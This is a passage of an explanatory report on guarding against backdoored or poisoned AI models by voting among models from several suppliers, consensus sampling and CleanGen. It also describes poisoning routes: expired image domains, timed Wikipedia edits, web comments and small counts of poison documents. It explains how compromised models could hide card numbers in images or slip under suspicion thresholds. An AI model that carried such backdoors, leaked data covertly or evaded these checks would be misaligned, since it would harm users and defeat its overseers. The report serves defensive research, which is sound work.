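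One to three contributors were dishonest. Each supplied 10% of the data, put its own trigger on every picture it contributed and labelled them all with its chosen target. On German traffic signs with one dishonest contributor, a network trained in the ordinary way got 93.5% of clean pictures right but only 0.5% of triggered ones. The contributor-aware system got 98.1% of clean pictures and 97.6% of triggered ones right. It also used a larger network and a different training method, so the improvement on clean pictures may not be due to voting.

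With three dishonest contributors out of five, the system still classified about 97% of triggered signs correctly, whichever trigger was on them. The dishonest majority failed because each member had a different trigger and a different target. At worst, they cast three votes for three different wrong answers, so the two honest classifiers could win with two votes. This supports the argument by Gao, Doan and colleagues that separate attackers would interfere with one another, but it assumes that the attackers differ. Three contributors who shared a trigger and a target would have held a majority of the votes.

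These attackers were also crude. A classifier whose labelled pictures all have the same label is unlikely to learn any other category, so an accuracy test would probably have exposed it. SafeNet's attackers avoided this by keeping clean examples, and they could coordinate, so that experiment was the harder test of voting.

Dawson and colleagues consider poisoned contributions a more realistic threat than a dishonest training company. They argue that outsourced training is rare and that a company caught planting a backdoor would ruin its reputation. Fear of being caught deters a company less if the backdoor is undetectable, although an attack that used the backdoor could still lead investigators to the company.

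### Replacing versions while the car is moving

An attacker may also compromise versions one by one after delivery, and the uncompromised versions can then lose their majority. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues combine voting with what they call rejuvenation. At regular intervals, the system briefly takes one version out of service and reloads it from a protected copy, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

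In one study, researchers trained three networks on German traffic signs and damaged each by inserting a single random weight, which cut accuracy from 92–96% to 75–77%. They used these measurements in a mathematical model where attacks compromise networks over time and reloading restores them. Reloading every 300 seconds raised the calculated reliability of a three-network system from 0.903 to 0.953, and of a single network from 0.848 to 0.920. A two-network system reached 0.967 because the voter gave no output when the networks disagreed, and the model did not count this as an error.

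The figures for three versions are doubtful because the model gives three damaged networks a score of 0.927, higher than the 0.882 it gives two healthy networks and one damaged one. This is apparently because the formula mistakenly multiplies one term by the error rate twice. With the standard formula, which the paper quotes, three damaged networks would score about 0.80.

In a driving test, researchers put three versions of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, in a simulated car to look for other vehicles and obstacles. During runs of about 30 seconds, they simulated a version becoming compromised, after 8 seconds on average, by inserting large random weights. With a reload every 3 seconds, the car had no collisions in 40 runs over eight routes. Without reloading, it collided in 33 of 40. On one route, they also tried longer intervals, with five runs each, and the car had one collision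 with a reload every 5 seconds, two with 7 and three with 9.

The test might overstate how well reloading works in practice, because the system picked a compromised version to reload two times out of three, which requires some ability to tell which versions are compromised. When the versions disagreed, the voter gave no output and the car kept its current speed and steering instead of slowing down, which a carmaker might not want.

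A vote can handle random damage more easily than backdoors, because random damage causes errors on ordinary pictures and doesn't push two damaged networks toward the same mistake. Reloading a model would not remove a backdoor that was there when the supplier delivered it, because the protected copy would contain the backdoor too. Wen and colleagues mention that the system could load a different model instead. If that model came from another supplier, an attacker would have to compromise more suppliers to be sure of a majority at a given moment.

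### Chips built from several vendors' parts

In each of these experiments, a single research team prepared all the models rather than buying them from separate companies. Chip designers, however, have developed defences for parts that do come from different vendors. They often buy ready-made circuit designs, called cores, whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. A core may contain a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that the designer has no practical way to find.

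*Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (2017) proposes several protections for chips that can be reconfigured after manufacture. In one, which is almost exactly the carmaker's scheme, the designer obtains the same core from at least three owners and takes a vote on the outputs. Another switches between at least two implementations of the core, which lowers the chance that a Trojan will disrupt the circuit. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri likewise combine duplication and diversity with isolation between the parts in *Building trustworthy systems using untrusted components*.

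A vote among three cores fails if two vendors plant Trojans that work together. Designers can guard against cooperation between two cores from the same vendor by restricting which vendor's core may perform each operation. This does not help when separate vendors collude, so the vote still depends on vendors not colluding.

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Svenda and colleagues, 2017) describes a cryptographic device built from several untrusted chips. The design aims for "backdoor-tolerance", meaning that the device keeps its security properties even if several chips are compromised. It stays secure as long as one chip resists the attack, whereas a two-of-three vote needs two honest versions. One is enough because cryptographic protocols divide the work among the chips. A sign classifier has to read the whole sign by itself, so the nearest equivalent is a unanimous vote.

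Chip vendors can also be less separate than they look. Two chips with different brand names may have come off the same production line, where one saboteur could have altered both. Companies that build devices from off-the-shelf chips see little of how those chips are made. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest that these companies choose manufacturers known to run their own factories.

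## How can models check one another when the output is text, code or an image?

Two uncompromised sign classifiers often give the same answer because they choose from only a few dozen labels, but two uncompromised language models almost never give the same long answer. Suppose models A and B each write a page of commented code with 100 places where either of two wordings would do. At each place, A picks the first wording 60% of the time and B independently picks it 40% of the time. The chance that they write identical pages is $0.48^{100}$, or about one in $10^{32}$. A voter that accepted only identical outputs would therefore abstain on practically every request, even with no compromised model in the group.

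For code, the company could run the programs and vote on their results, as in N-version programming. Voting catches wrong results on the inputs the company uses, but it misses a security hole that an intruder can exploit later with an unusual input, because the program works correctly until then. A compromised image generator can hide a message, such as a stolen card number, in a picture that looks ordinary. Researchers have proved that some forms of this technique, called steganography, are undetectable from the picture alone.

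Another approach is to compare how likely each model was to produce the output. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the model's probability of writing that text, even if the text came from elsewhere. Some image generators work the same way.

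### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, used these probabilities to build a counterpart to voting. If A wrote a text and B would have written it with about the same probability, the text is no more suspicious coming from A than from B. If only A would have written it, the method will probably reject it, however good it is. They accept this loss because the only model with a brilliant answer may also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. It looked like the best design available but turned out years later to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

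The buyer has $k$ models and chooses two numbers: $s$, how many of them it assumes are safe, and $R$, how many attempts to allow. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it write an output $y$.
2. Ask all $k$ models for their probability of writing $y$, and sort the answers from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the mean of the $s$ smallest values divided by the mean of all $k$:

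$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(y)}$$

If the method rejects all $R$ outputs, it abstains.

The guarantee is that for any set $U$ of unsafe outputs, the chance of delivering one is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. Nobody has to define $U$ in advance or know which models are safe. The proof is short. The chance of drawing $y$ in a given attempt is the mean of all $k$ probabilities, which is also the bottom of the fraction. The two cancel, so the chance of drawing and accepting $y$ is just the mean of the $s$ smallest values. Over $R$ attempts, the chance of delivering $y$ is at most $R$ times that. For each $y$, the $s$ smallest values add up to no more than the values from any fixed group $S$ of $s$ models. Adding over all unsafe outputs gives

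$$q(U)\;\le\; R\sum_{y\in U}\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)\;\le\;\frac{R}{s}\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U)$$

where $q(U)$ is the chance that the method delivers something unsafe. Choosing the $s$ safest models as $S$ gives the guarantee.

Kalai and colleagues also describe the attacker's remaining power as if the safe models had written $R$ candidates and the attacker could only choose which one to deliver, if any. With $R=4$, the attacker has five options and can leak at most $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits of information per prompt. Over a thousand prompts, that could add up to more than 2,000 bits.

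### A worked example with three models

Suppose there are only two possible outputs, one safe and one unsafe. Models A and B are honest and give the unsafe output a probability of 0.001. Model C is compromised and gives the unsafe output a probability of 1 because the prompt contains its trigger. The buyer sets $s=2$.

| | Unsafe output | Safe output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, each | 0.001 | 0.999 |
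| C | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of all three | 0.334 | 0.666 |
| Mean of the two smallest | 0.001 | 0.4995 |
| Chance of acceptance once drawn | 0.3% | 75% |

A company that picked one of the three models at random would get the unsafe output 33% of the time. Consensus sampling draws it equally often but nearly always rejects it. Each attempt ends in acceptance with probability $Z=0.001+0.4995=0.5005$, so the chance of abstaining after four attempts is $(1-Z)^4\approx0.062$. The chance of delivering the unsafe output is

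$$\frac{0.001}{0.5005}\times(1-0.062)\approx0.0019$$

which is within the guaranteed limit of $4\times0.001=0.004$.

If B is also compromised and gives the same unsafe output a probability of 1, the two smallest probabilities are 0.001 and 1 for that output and both 0 for the safe one, so the method can never accept the safe output. It returns the unsafe output 94% of the time and abstains otherwise, which is worse than picking a model at random, where the unsafe output appears 67% of the time.

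| Compromised models | $s$ | Delivers unsafe output | Delivers safe output | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 0.19% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| B and C, same output | 2 | 93.8% | 0% | 6.2% |
| C | 1 | 0.4% | 0% | 99.6% |
| B and C, same output | 1 | 0.4% | 0% | 99.6% |

Setting $s=1$ works like a unanimity rule, because a single compromised model can block every safe output by giving it a probability of zero.

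With longer outputs, two attackers also have to agree on the wording. If B's backdoor produces one flawed program and C's produces another, only one model is likely to produce each program, so the method rejects either one nearly every time. It also rejects A's honest program, because neither B nor C would have produced it, so the company gets no answer rather than a sabotaged one.

The guarantee is relative to what honest models do, and honest models also make mistakes when they write code. Suppose A and B each leave a certain security hole in 10% of their programs, and C's backdoor always leaves that hole. If we treat all programs with the hole as one output and all other programs as another, the same calculation gives an unsafe rate of 17%. An attacker therefore does better with a common flaw than with a rare one.

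### Overlap and abstention

The example kept abstention low by giving A and B identical probabilities. Real models differ, and the measure that matters is their overlap, the extent to which they give the same outputs similar probabilities. For two models it is

$$\Delta=\sum_y\min\big(p_A(y),\,p_B(y)\big)$$

which is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they could never write the same thing.

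With three models and $s=2$, one compromised model can push down only one of the three probabilities for any output. The second-smallest value is therefore at least the smaller of A's and B's. The mean of the two smallest is at least half of that, so an attempt succeeds with probability at least $\Delta/2$, and

$$\Pr[\text{abstain}]\le\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{2}\right)^R$$

In general, $s$ replaces the 2, and $\Delta$ is the largest overlap among any $k-s+1$ of the safe models. The bound requires a majority of the models to be safe. If two of four models are compromised and $s=2$, they can assign zero probability to every output the safe models would produce, and those two zeros are then the two smallest values.

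With an overlap of 0.2, the upper bound on the chance of abstaining is 66% for four attempts, and it takes 29 attempts to bring it below 5%. Each extra attempt also raises the upper limit on risk. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other rule can abstain less often without a higher worst-case risk.

Longer outputs make the trade-off between abstention and risk much worse. In the example with 100 places where the wording can vary, the overlap between the two models is about 0.044. That is far higher than the one-in-$10^{32}$ chance of identical pages, which is why the method compares probabilities. Even so, getting the abstention bound below 5% would take about 135 attempts. With 1,000 such places, the overlap falls below one in a billion, and the company would need tens of billions of attempts. The bound on risk would then be tens of billions of times the honest models' risk, which is useless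 unless that risk is extremely small.

The example may be too pessimistic, because it treats each choice of wording as independent. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to stick to whatever convention the text already uses. If the first choice settled all the later ones, the overlap would stay at 0.8 however long the page was. But measurements so far are discouraging. Consensus sampling grew out of a copyright defence in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), whose experiments found little overlap even between language models trained by the same method.

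Vyas and colleagues got around this by combining two models one token at a time. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original, but the permitted increase in probability compounds from token to token. They argue that the chance of reproducing a protected passage still shrinks exponentially with its length, since a model that never saw the passage becomes even less likely to write it word for word. They acknowledge that their assumptions do not hold strictly in practice. The argument also depends on the harmful text being long, and a planted security hole may be a single changed character.

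Kalai and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the models' outputs overlap more. For example, large models could give short hints to a small model that is unlikely to be capable of hidden sabotage. The small model would write the answer, and the large models could then check that it is valid. Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by $2^L$, capped at 1. With $L=10$ the method abstains much less often, but the limit on risk is 1,024 times as high. They defend such a loose setting by arguing that an attacker who does not know the honest models' probabilities may be unable to exploit it. They mostly leave these ideas for future work.

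### The test with hidden card numbers

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images from tokens. They wrote 30 prompts, such as "a horse running through a meadow", and made up a 20-digit card number for each. Two of the three sources generated ordinary images. The third hid the card number in its images, and a decoder could recover the number from all 150 of them.

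| Method | Unsafe images | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 33% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R=1$ | 0% | 37% |
| $R=2$ | 0% | 23% |
| $R=3$ | 0% | 10% |
| $R=4$ | 0% | 0% |

Because the test used only 30 prompts, finding no unsafe images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 12%. The same limit applies to the abstention rate at $R=4$, where there were no abstentions. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so their overlap was complete. In that case, the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%, close to the observed rates. Using two image models from different companies would lead to more abstentions.

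The attacker was deliberately simple. For a given prompt, this third source gave a probability of 1 to its own image and 0 to every other, which made it as easy as possible to detect by comparing probabilities. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It confirms that the mechanism works on real image tokens, but a more careful attacker would spread the hidden number over many images that the honest models might also have produced.

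They expect the method to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker using a backdoor has to plant it in more than $k-s$ of the models. But some jailbreaks are universal: one prompt works on many models, whoever trained them. Such a prompt may lead all the honest models to give an unsafe answer a high probability, and consensus sampling would then output it.

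### What happens when the system must always answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling that never abstains. It argues that users who need a diagnosis, a proof or a program cannot use a refusal. The variant makes the same $R$ attempts but keeps the rejected outputs. If every attempt fails, it takes the $s$ outputs that came closest to acceptance (or all of them, if $R$ is smaller than $s$). For each of these, it adds up the $n-s$ largest of the probabilities assigned by the $n$ models, then delivers the output with the highest total.

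This last step favours the attacker because a compromised model can put all of its probability on one text, while an honest model spreads its probability over a huge number of possible texts. In the worked example with C compromised, the fallback runs on the 6.2% of prompts where ordinary consensus sampling abstains. On those prompts it returns the unsafe output 59% of the time, because C's probability of 1 exceeds the honest models' 0.999. That raises the overall unsafe rate from 0.19% to 3.9%.

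The chance of needing the fallback after $R$ attempts is $(1-Z)^R$, which is small only when $R$ is well above $1/Z$. The paper's proof that the fallback adds negligible risk relies only on $Z$ being greater than zero. If $Z$ is one in a billion, the system still needs the fallback 99.9% of the time after a million attempts, and for long texts $1/Z$ can grow exponentially with length. The theorem therefore gives no protection where overlap is low, which is where abstention was already a problem.

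In the extreme case, no two of the three models can write the same text, so ordinary consensus sampling always abstains. Under the variant with four attempts, every output has an acceptance probability of zero, so the choice of the two finalists is arbitrary. If the choice is random, at least one finalist comes from C 56% of the time, and the variant then outputs C's text. The company would have been safer picking one of the three models at random, which would select C only a third of the time.

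The paper's experiments seem to favour the variant. Their "safe rate" is the share of all runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of runs that ended with a compromised model's answer.

| Setting | Method | From a safe model | Abstained | From a compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
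| Safe majority | Reliable variant | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Compromised models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Compromised models collude | Reliable variant | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The variant delivered about twice as many answers from compromised models. But a larger share of its answers came from safe models (83% against 72% with a safe majority, and 68% against 9% under collusion). These figures are based on which model wrote each answer, not on whether the answer was harmful, so a harmless sentence from a compromised model counts as a failure even if every safe model would have written it too. The researchers simulated the compromised models by perturbing the probabilities of safe ones.

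With a companion feature, once someone finds that an answer was unsafe, the system handles similar prompts without the model that gave that answer the highest probability. The feature identified compromised models with about 90% accuracy, but it depends on someone noticing the unsafe answer, and an undetectable flaw may go unnoticed until an intruder exploits it.

Whether a system should be allowed to abstain when its models disagree depends on what the company can do instead. A programming team can write the function itself or pass the request to a reviewer. A chatbot operator with no staff to take over has neither option and may prefer some answer to none. But an attacker can cause disagreement on purpose, and a system that must answer anyway has to choose between the models when it has the least evidence for trusting any of them.

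### Checking one token at a time

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, avoided the problem of whole-text overlap by comparing two models at each token. The target model, which may have a backdoor, writes the answer. A reference model, which can be weaker, calculates its own probability for each token, and the method computes a suspicion score:

$$s_t=\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P_{\text{reference}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

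Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{1:t-1}$ is everything before it. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and any tokens the target generated after it. The reference model supplies a replacement, and the target continues from there. Models without backdoors can assign different probabilities to the next token without the score reaching 20, and on ordinary prompts CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens.

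The researchers tested it on five published backdoors in language models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Backdoor's effect | Success without CleanGen | Success with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slants the sentiment of answers | 35% | 2% |
| Adds a line to generated code | 45% | 0% |
| Promotes a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful answers in a single exchange | 77% | 3% |
| Harmful answers over several exchanges | 65% | 2% |

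Generating a token took 1.3 times as long on average. The delay is small because the reference model checks four tokens in one pass. Checking one token at a time would have raised the figure to 1.85, and checking twenty at a time would have raised it to 1.93, because one suspicious token then wastes more of the text after it. Scores on a standard helpfulness test hardly changed.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, retested CleanGen against a new attack of their own and two older ones. Their backdoor responds to the emotional tone of a request, such as anger or excessive politeness, so it has no fixed trigger phrase to search for. On Llama 2, it succeeded 99.55% of the time with no defense, 99.45% after a filter had removed unusual words from the prompts, and 94.1% after further training on clean data. CleanGen reduced the success rate to 0%, and did the same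 for the two older backdoors, which had succeeded 89.95% and 98.75% of the time. Comparing models works here because a model without the backdoor should give the attacker's sentence a low probability, whatever the trigger.

Liu and colleagues used a clean reference model that suited the task. They warn that their result may not hold if the reference model is missing or poorly matched, or if the supplier returns only text.

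Li, Xu and colleagues also tried reference models that contained a different attacker's backdoor, and the target's backdoor then succeeded at most 5% of the time. This supports the idea that separately compromised models can check each other, but it does not show what happens when the prompt contains the reference model's trigger. The reference could then give almost no probability to any ordinary token, so CleanGen would treat them all as suspicious and the reference would end up writing the answer. Because two models cannot form a majority, CleanGen has to use the reference's output whenever they disagree strongly.

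The threshold also leaves room for attack. If the reference gives a harmful token a probability of 5%, the target can raise it to 80% without being caught, because the ratio of 16 is below the threshold. Ten such tokens in a row would make a harmful sentence about a trillion times as likely as it is under the reference model. Unlike consensus sampling, CleanGen doesn't guarantee a limit on the risk for the whole output. Its original test also didn't use backdoors designed to stay under the threshold.

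CleanGen also requires both models to have the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, and unrelated models often don't. The easiest reference model to use is therefore a relative of the target, possibly built on the same base model, and related models may share a backdoor. In that case both give the harmful token a high probability and the score stays near 1. Consensus sampling avoids the requirement by comparing whole texts, which each model can split in its own way. (Each product of token probabilities is then a slight underestimate, since a model could write the same text using a different split.)

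### Which suppliers reveal the probabilities?

A company that has the models' weights can calculate all of these probabilities itself. A company that buys access through an API depends on what the supplier returns, and many suppliers now return less than they used to. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed the main commercial models released up to March 2026.

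| Model | Release | Token probabilities | Alternatives listed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 2024–2025 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025, March 2026 | Only in some configurations | Up to 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025, February 2026 | No | None |
| All Claude models | Any | No | None |

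A buyer could not have run consensus sampling across the newest models from these three companies. Access to these values can also depend on how a model is configured. OpenAI's interface does not support log probabilities, the usual format for these values, with reasoning models, according to an error message quoted in a thread on the company's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. These models work through a problem before answering, so their probability of giving a certain answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. The token probabilities of the answer alone would not be enough even if the interface provided them.

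Access to log probabilities is patchy elsewhere too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 suppliers, returned log probabilities for 5 to 20 alternatives per token. The values varied between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the result. Small variations would not affect a threshold of 20, but they could add up over a thousand tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports that commercial services often return 20 or fewer alternatives, whereas open-source software for running models can return the probability of each token.

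Consensus sampling needs the probability that one model assigns to a text another model wrote. According to *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), some commercial services give probabilities for the tokens they generate but don't score text that the customer supplies. A short list of alternative tokens isn't enough, because the token of interest may not be on it. CleanGen could sometimes work with a short list if the reference model can continue a given text. If the fifth token on the reference model's list has a probability of 0.5%, any unlisted token has at most that probability, so an unlisted token to which the target model gives 80% is clearly over the threshold. Comparing models from different suppliers token by token is still difficult. *LLMbench* (2026) points out that a token in GPT-4o is not the same unit as a token in Gemini 2.0 Flash.

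The guarantee of consensus sampling assumes that each model's reported probabilities match how often it actually produces each output. Suppose C's supplier runs a server that reports a probability of zero for everything, including the unsafe output that C always writes. In the worked example, the mean of the two smallest values is then always three quarters of the mean of all three, so the method is equally likely to accept safe and unsafe outputs. The unsafe rate returns to 33%, the same as with no protection. A buyer who runs the weights can rule this out, which is a strong reason to prefer models with downloadable weights.

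### Short decisions are easier

In many uses, a language model only has to choose from a short list of options, such as whether to approve a payment, whether to run a command, or which of four dates to pick. Overlap is then much less of a problem, because honest models can easily give the same answer. Kalai and colleagues note that agreement and overlap coincide exactly for yes-or-no decisions, and that chemical formulas and factual identifications may also allow substantial overlap.

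Token probabilities can be hard to get even here. A user on OpenAI's forum reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list of probabilities came back empty whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format, which is how a program would normally request such a decision. But a buyer can ask a model to state its probabilities in its answer. *System1-Arena* (2026) does this with closed models, giving them the question and the allowed options and asking for a probability for each, adding up to 1. Such figures used to have a poor reputation, but Hsiao found that, on OpenAI's newer top models, a carefully prompted confidence figure performed better on subjective tasks than a score computed from token probabilities.

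When there are only a few options, the buyer can draw the answer from the probabilities each model states, so a supplier cannot report one distribution and sample from another. But a compromised model can still skew the result through the probabilities it states, as in soft voting, so consensus sampling may be the wrong tool. Suppose A and B give a fraudulent payment a 2% and a 5% chance of deserving approval, and C gives it 100%. With $s=2$ and $R=4$, consensus sampling approves the payment about 6% of the time. A majority vote, with each model voting for its preferred answer, would refuse it every time by two to one, and it requires no probabilities.

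A company can therefore restructure a task so that its models vote on the important decisions. An office assistant program might let one model draft an email while three models vote on the recipient and on whether to attach a file. A compromised model could then not redirect the file to an attacker by itself. But an email can be worded in many ways, so a compromised model that drafts it could still hide a message in the wording.

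## Can one poisoned public dataset reach every supplier?

If someone slips images of stickered stop signs into a public collection that all three suppliers download, the carmaker buys three models with the same backdoor. Adding more suppliers cannot remove this shared risk. Its size depends partly on how much data the suppliers have in common and partly on what each does with it.

### How much data suppliers share

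Training a language model starts with pretraining on a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions or do a particular job. Much of the pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three large open collections. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of Dolma 3.

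Two datasets drawn from Common Crawl may contain different pages because their makers filter it differently. These makers publish their sources, but it is harder to find out what a closed commercial model was trained on. Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl as a stand-in for what the big AI companies collect, and they caution that the companies' own crawlers may differ in scope, frequency and filtering. A buyer therefore can't work out from figures based on Common Crawl how much training data two commercial suppliers share.

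Image datasets with different names can share a source. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset consist almost entirely of images from a larger dataset, LAION-2B-en. Two suppliers that each used a different one of these datasets would look independent, even though almost all the images in both come from the same collection.

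Training data probably overlaps most in languages with little text online, where suppliers have few alternatives. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that government-controlled outlets account for up to 17.8% of the web data available in Uyghur.

### What it costs to get in

Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could have cheaply poisoned the big image collections of the early 2020s. Most of these collections were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user had to download the pictures. Some addresses were on domains whose owners had stopped paying for them, so anyone could buy the domain and serve a different picture under the old caption. For \$60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The researchers bought a few domains in each of ten collections, served no pictures, and over six months counted more than 800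 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. When they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, the trained model misclassified a chosen image in the way the attacker wanted 60% of the time. Poisoning a tiny share of a huge collection can therefore be enough to cause a targeted error, although this attack did not create a backdoor with a reusable trigger.

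Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way, through the snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that many developers train on. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before its turn. The false text would stay in the snapshot, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live page quickly. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, ignoring limits such as bans on the attacker's account. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%.

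The maintainers of six image collections now publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, which no longer matches if the file changes, and the most popular download tool can check it. But three collections released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, came without hashes. Checking can also reject usable pictures, because harmless resizing changes the hash too. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had carried out the domain attack and found none.

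Download dates matter to a buyer comparing suppliers, even when the suppliers name the same dataset. A supplier who downloaded the pictures before a domain changed hands has the clean version, but one who downloaded them a year later may not.

Graf and colleagues studied a newer route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated the attack on archived pages instead of posting anything. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three gives

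$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

so an attacker who tried pages at random would get text from about one in 750 into the training set. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, turned out to be useless for this, because the crawler does not capture their content.

### Why adding clean data does not dilute the poison

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to express the poison an attacker needs as a percentage, which suggested that bigger datasets were safer. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training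 set. They chose a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of a 600-million-parameter model's, yet the effect was about equally strong. The pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

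*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that make hidden calls to software tools. In 161 training runs of one 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples were 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more poisoned examples, backdoors were common regardless of what share of the data was poisoned.

Suppliers can't rely on diluting a poisoned public dataset with their own data. Suppose suppliers A and B both use the dataset, and B adds ten times as much data of its own. Most of B's training set is now separate from A's, but it still contains every poisoned example that A's does. A low percentage of overlap between two suppliers' data therefore shouldn't reassure a buyer if the overlap includes a few hundred poisoned examples.

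The figure of 250 applies to gibberish, though, and more useful attacks seem to need more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining text of models that they later turned into agents using only clean data. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered requests. That result comes from a single training run. With 200 times as much poisoned text, or 0.1% of the total, the rate was 10.5% for the rare string but 92.7% for a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths.

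### Different architectures, same poison

The case for voting relies on a backdoor staying within the model that someone tampered with, but poisoning a shared dataset tampers with every model trained on it. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, states that backdoors planted in one family of language models rarely carry over to others. This is reassuring about a trigger made for one supplier's model, but it does not cover the case where several suppliers train on the same poisoned data.

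*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested this with image classifiers. The attacker slightly altered 1% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 and left the labels correct, so a person looking through the data would see nothing odd. A small coloured patch then acted as the trigger. When the attacker knew which type of network the victim would train, the attack worked 73% to 85% of the time. The table shows the results when the attacker prepared the poison using other types of network.

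| Networks the attacker prepared the poison on | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on MobileNet-V2 | Success on VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 only | not tested | 29% | 32% |
| The two types other than the victim's | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| A mix that included the victim's type | 68% | 67% | 85% |

An attack succeeds much less often when the attacker guesses the wrong architecture, but preparing for several types makes that drop much smaller. Souri and colleagues did not test a vote among the networks. If we take the success rates in the last row and assume that the three networks fail independently from picture to picture, the attacker would win a two-of-three vote 83% of the time. That is higher than the 73% average for a single network because voting amplifies whatever most of the networks do. Results also varied widely between trials, from almost complete success to very little, depending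 on which categories the attacker wanted to confuse.

Poisoning also transfers unevenly between medical image models. *BAPLe++* (2026) reports on poisoned prompts, which are add-on inputs that hospitals might share to adapt a general model to a task. For chest and other radiology images, prompts poisoned for MedCLIP stayed almost fully effective on the separately built BioMedCLIP, but prompts poisoned for BioMedCLIP weakened considerably on MedCLIP.

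### What a supplier's own training can undo

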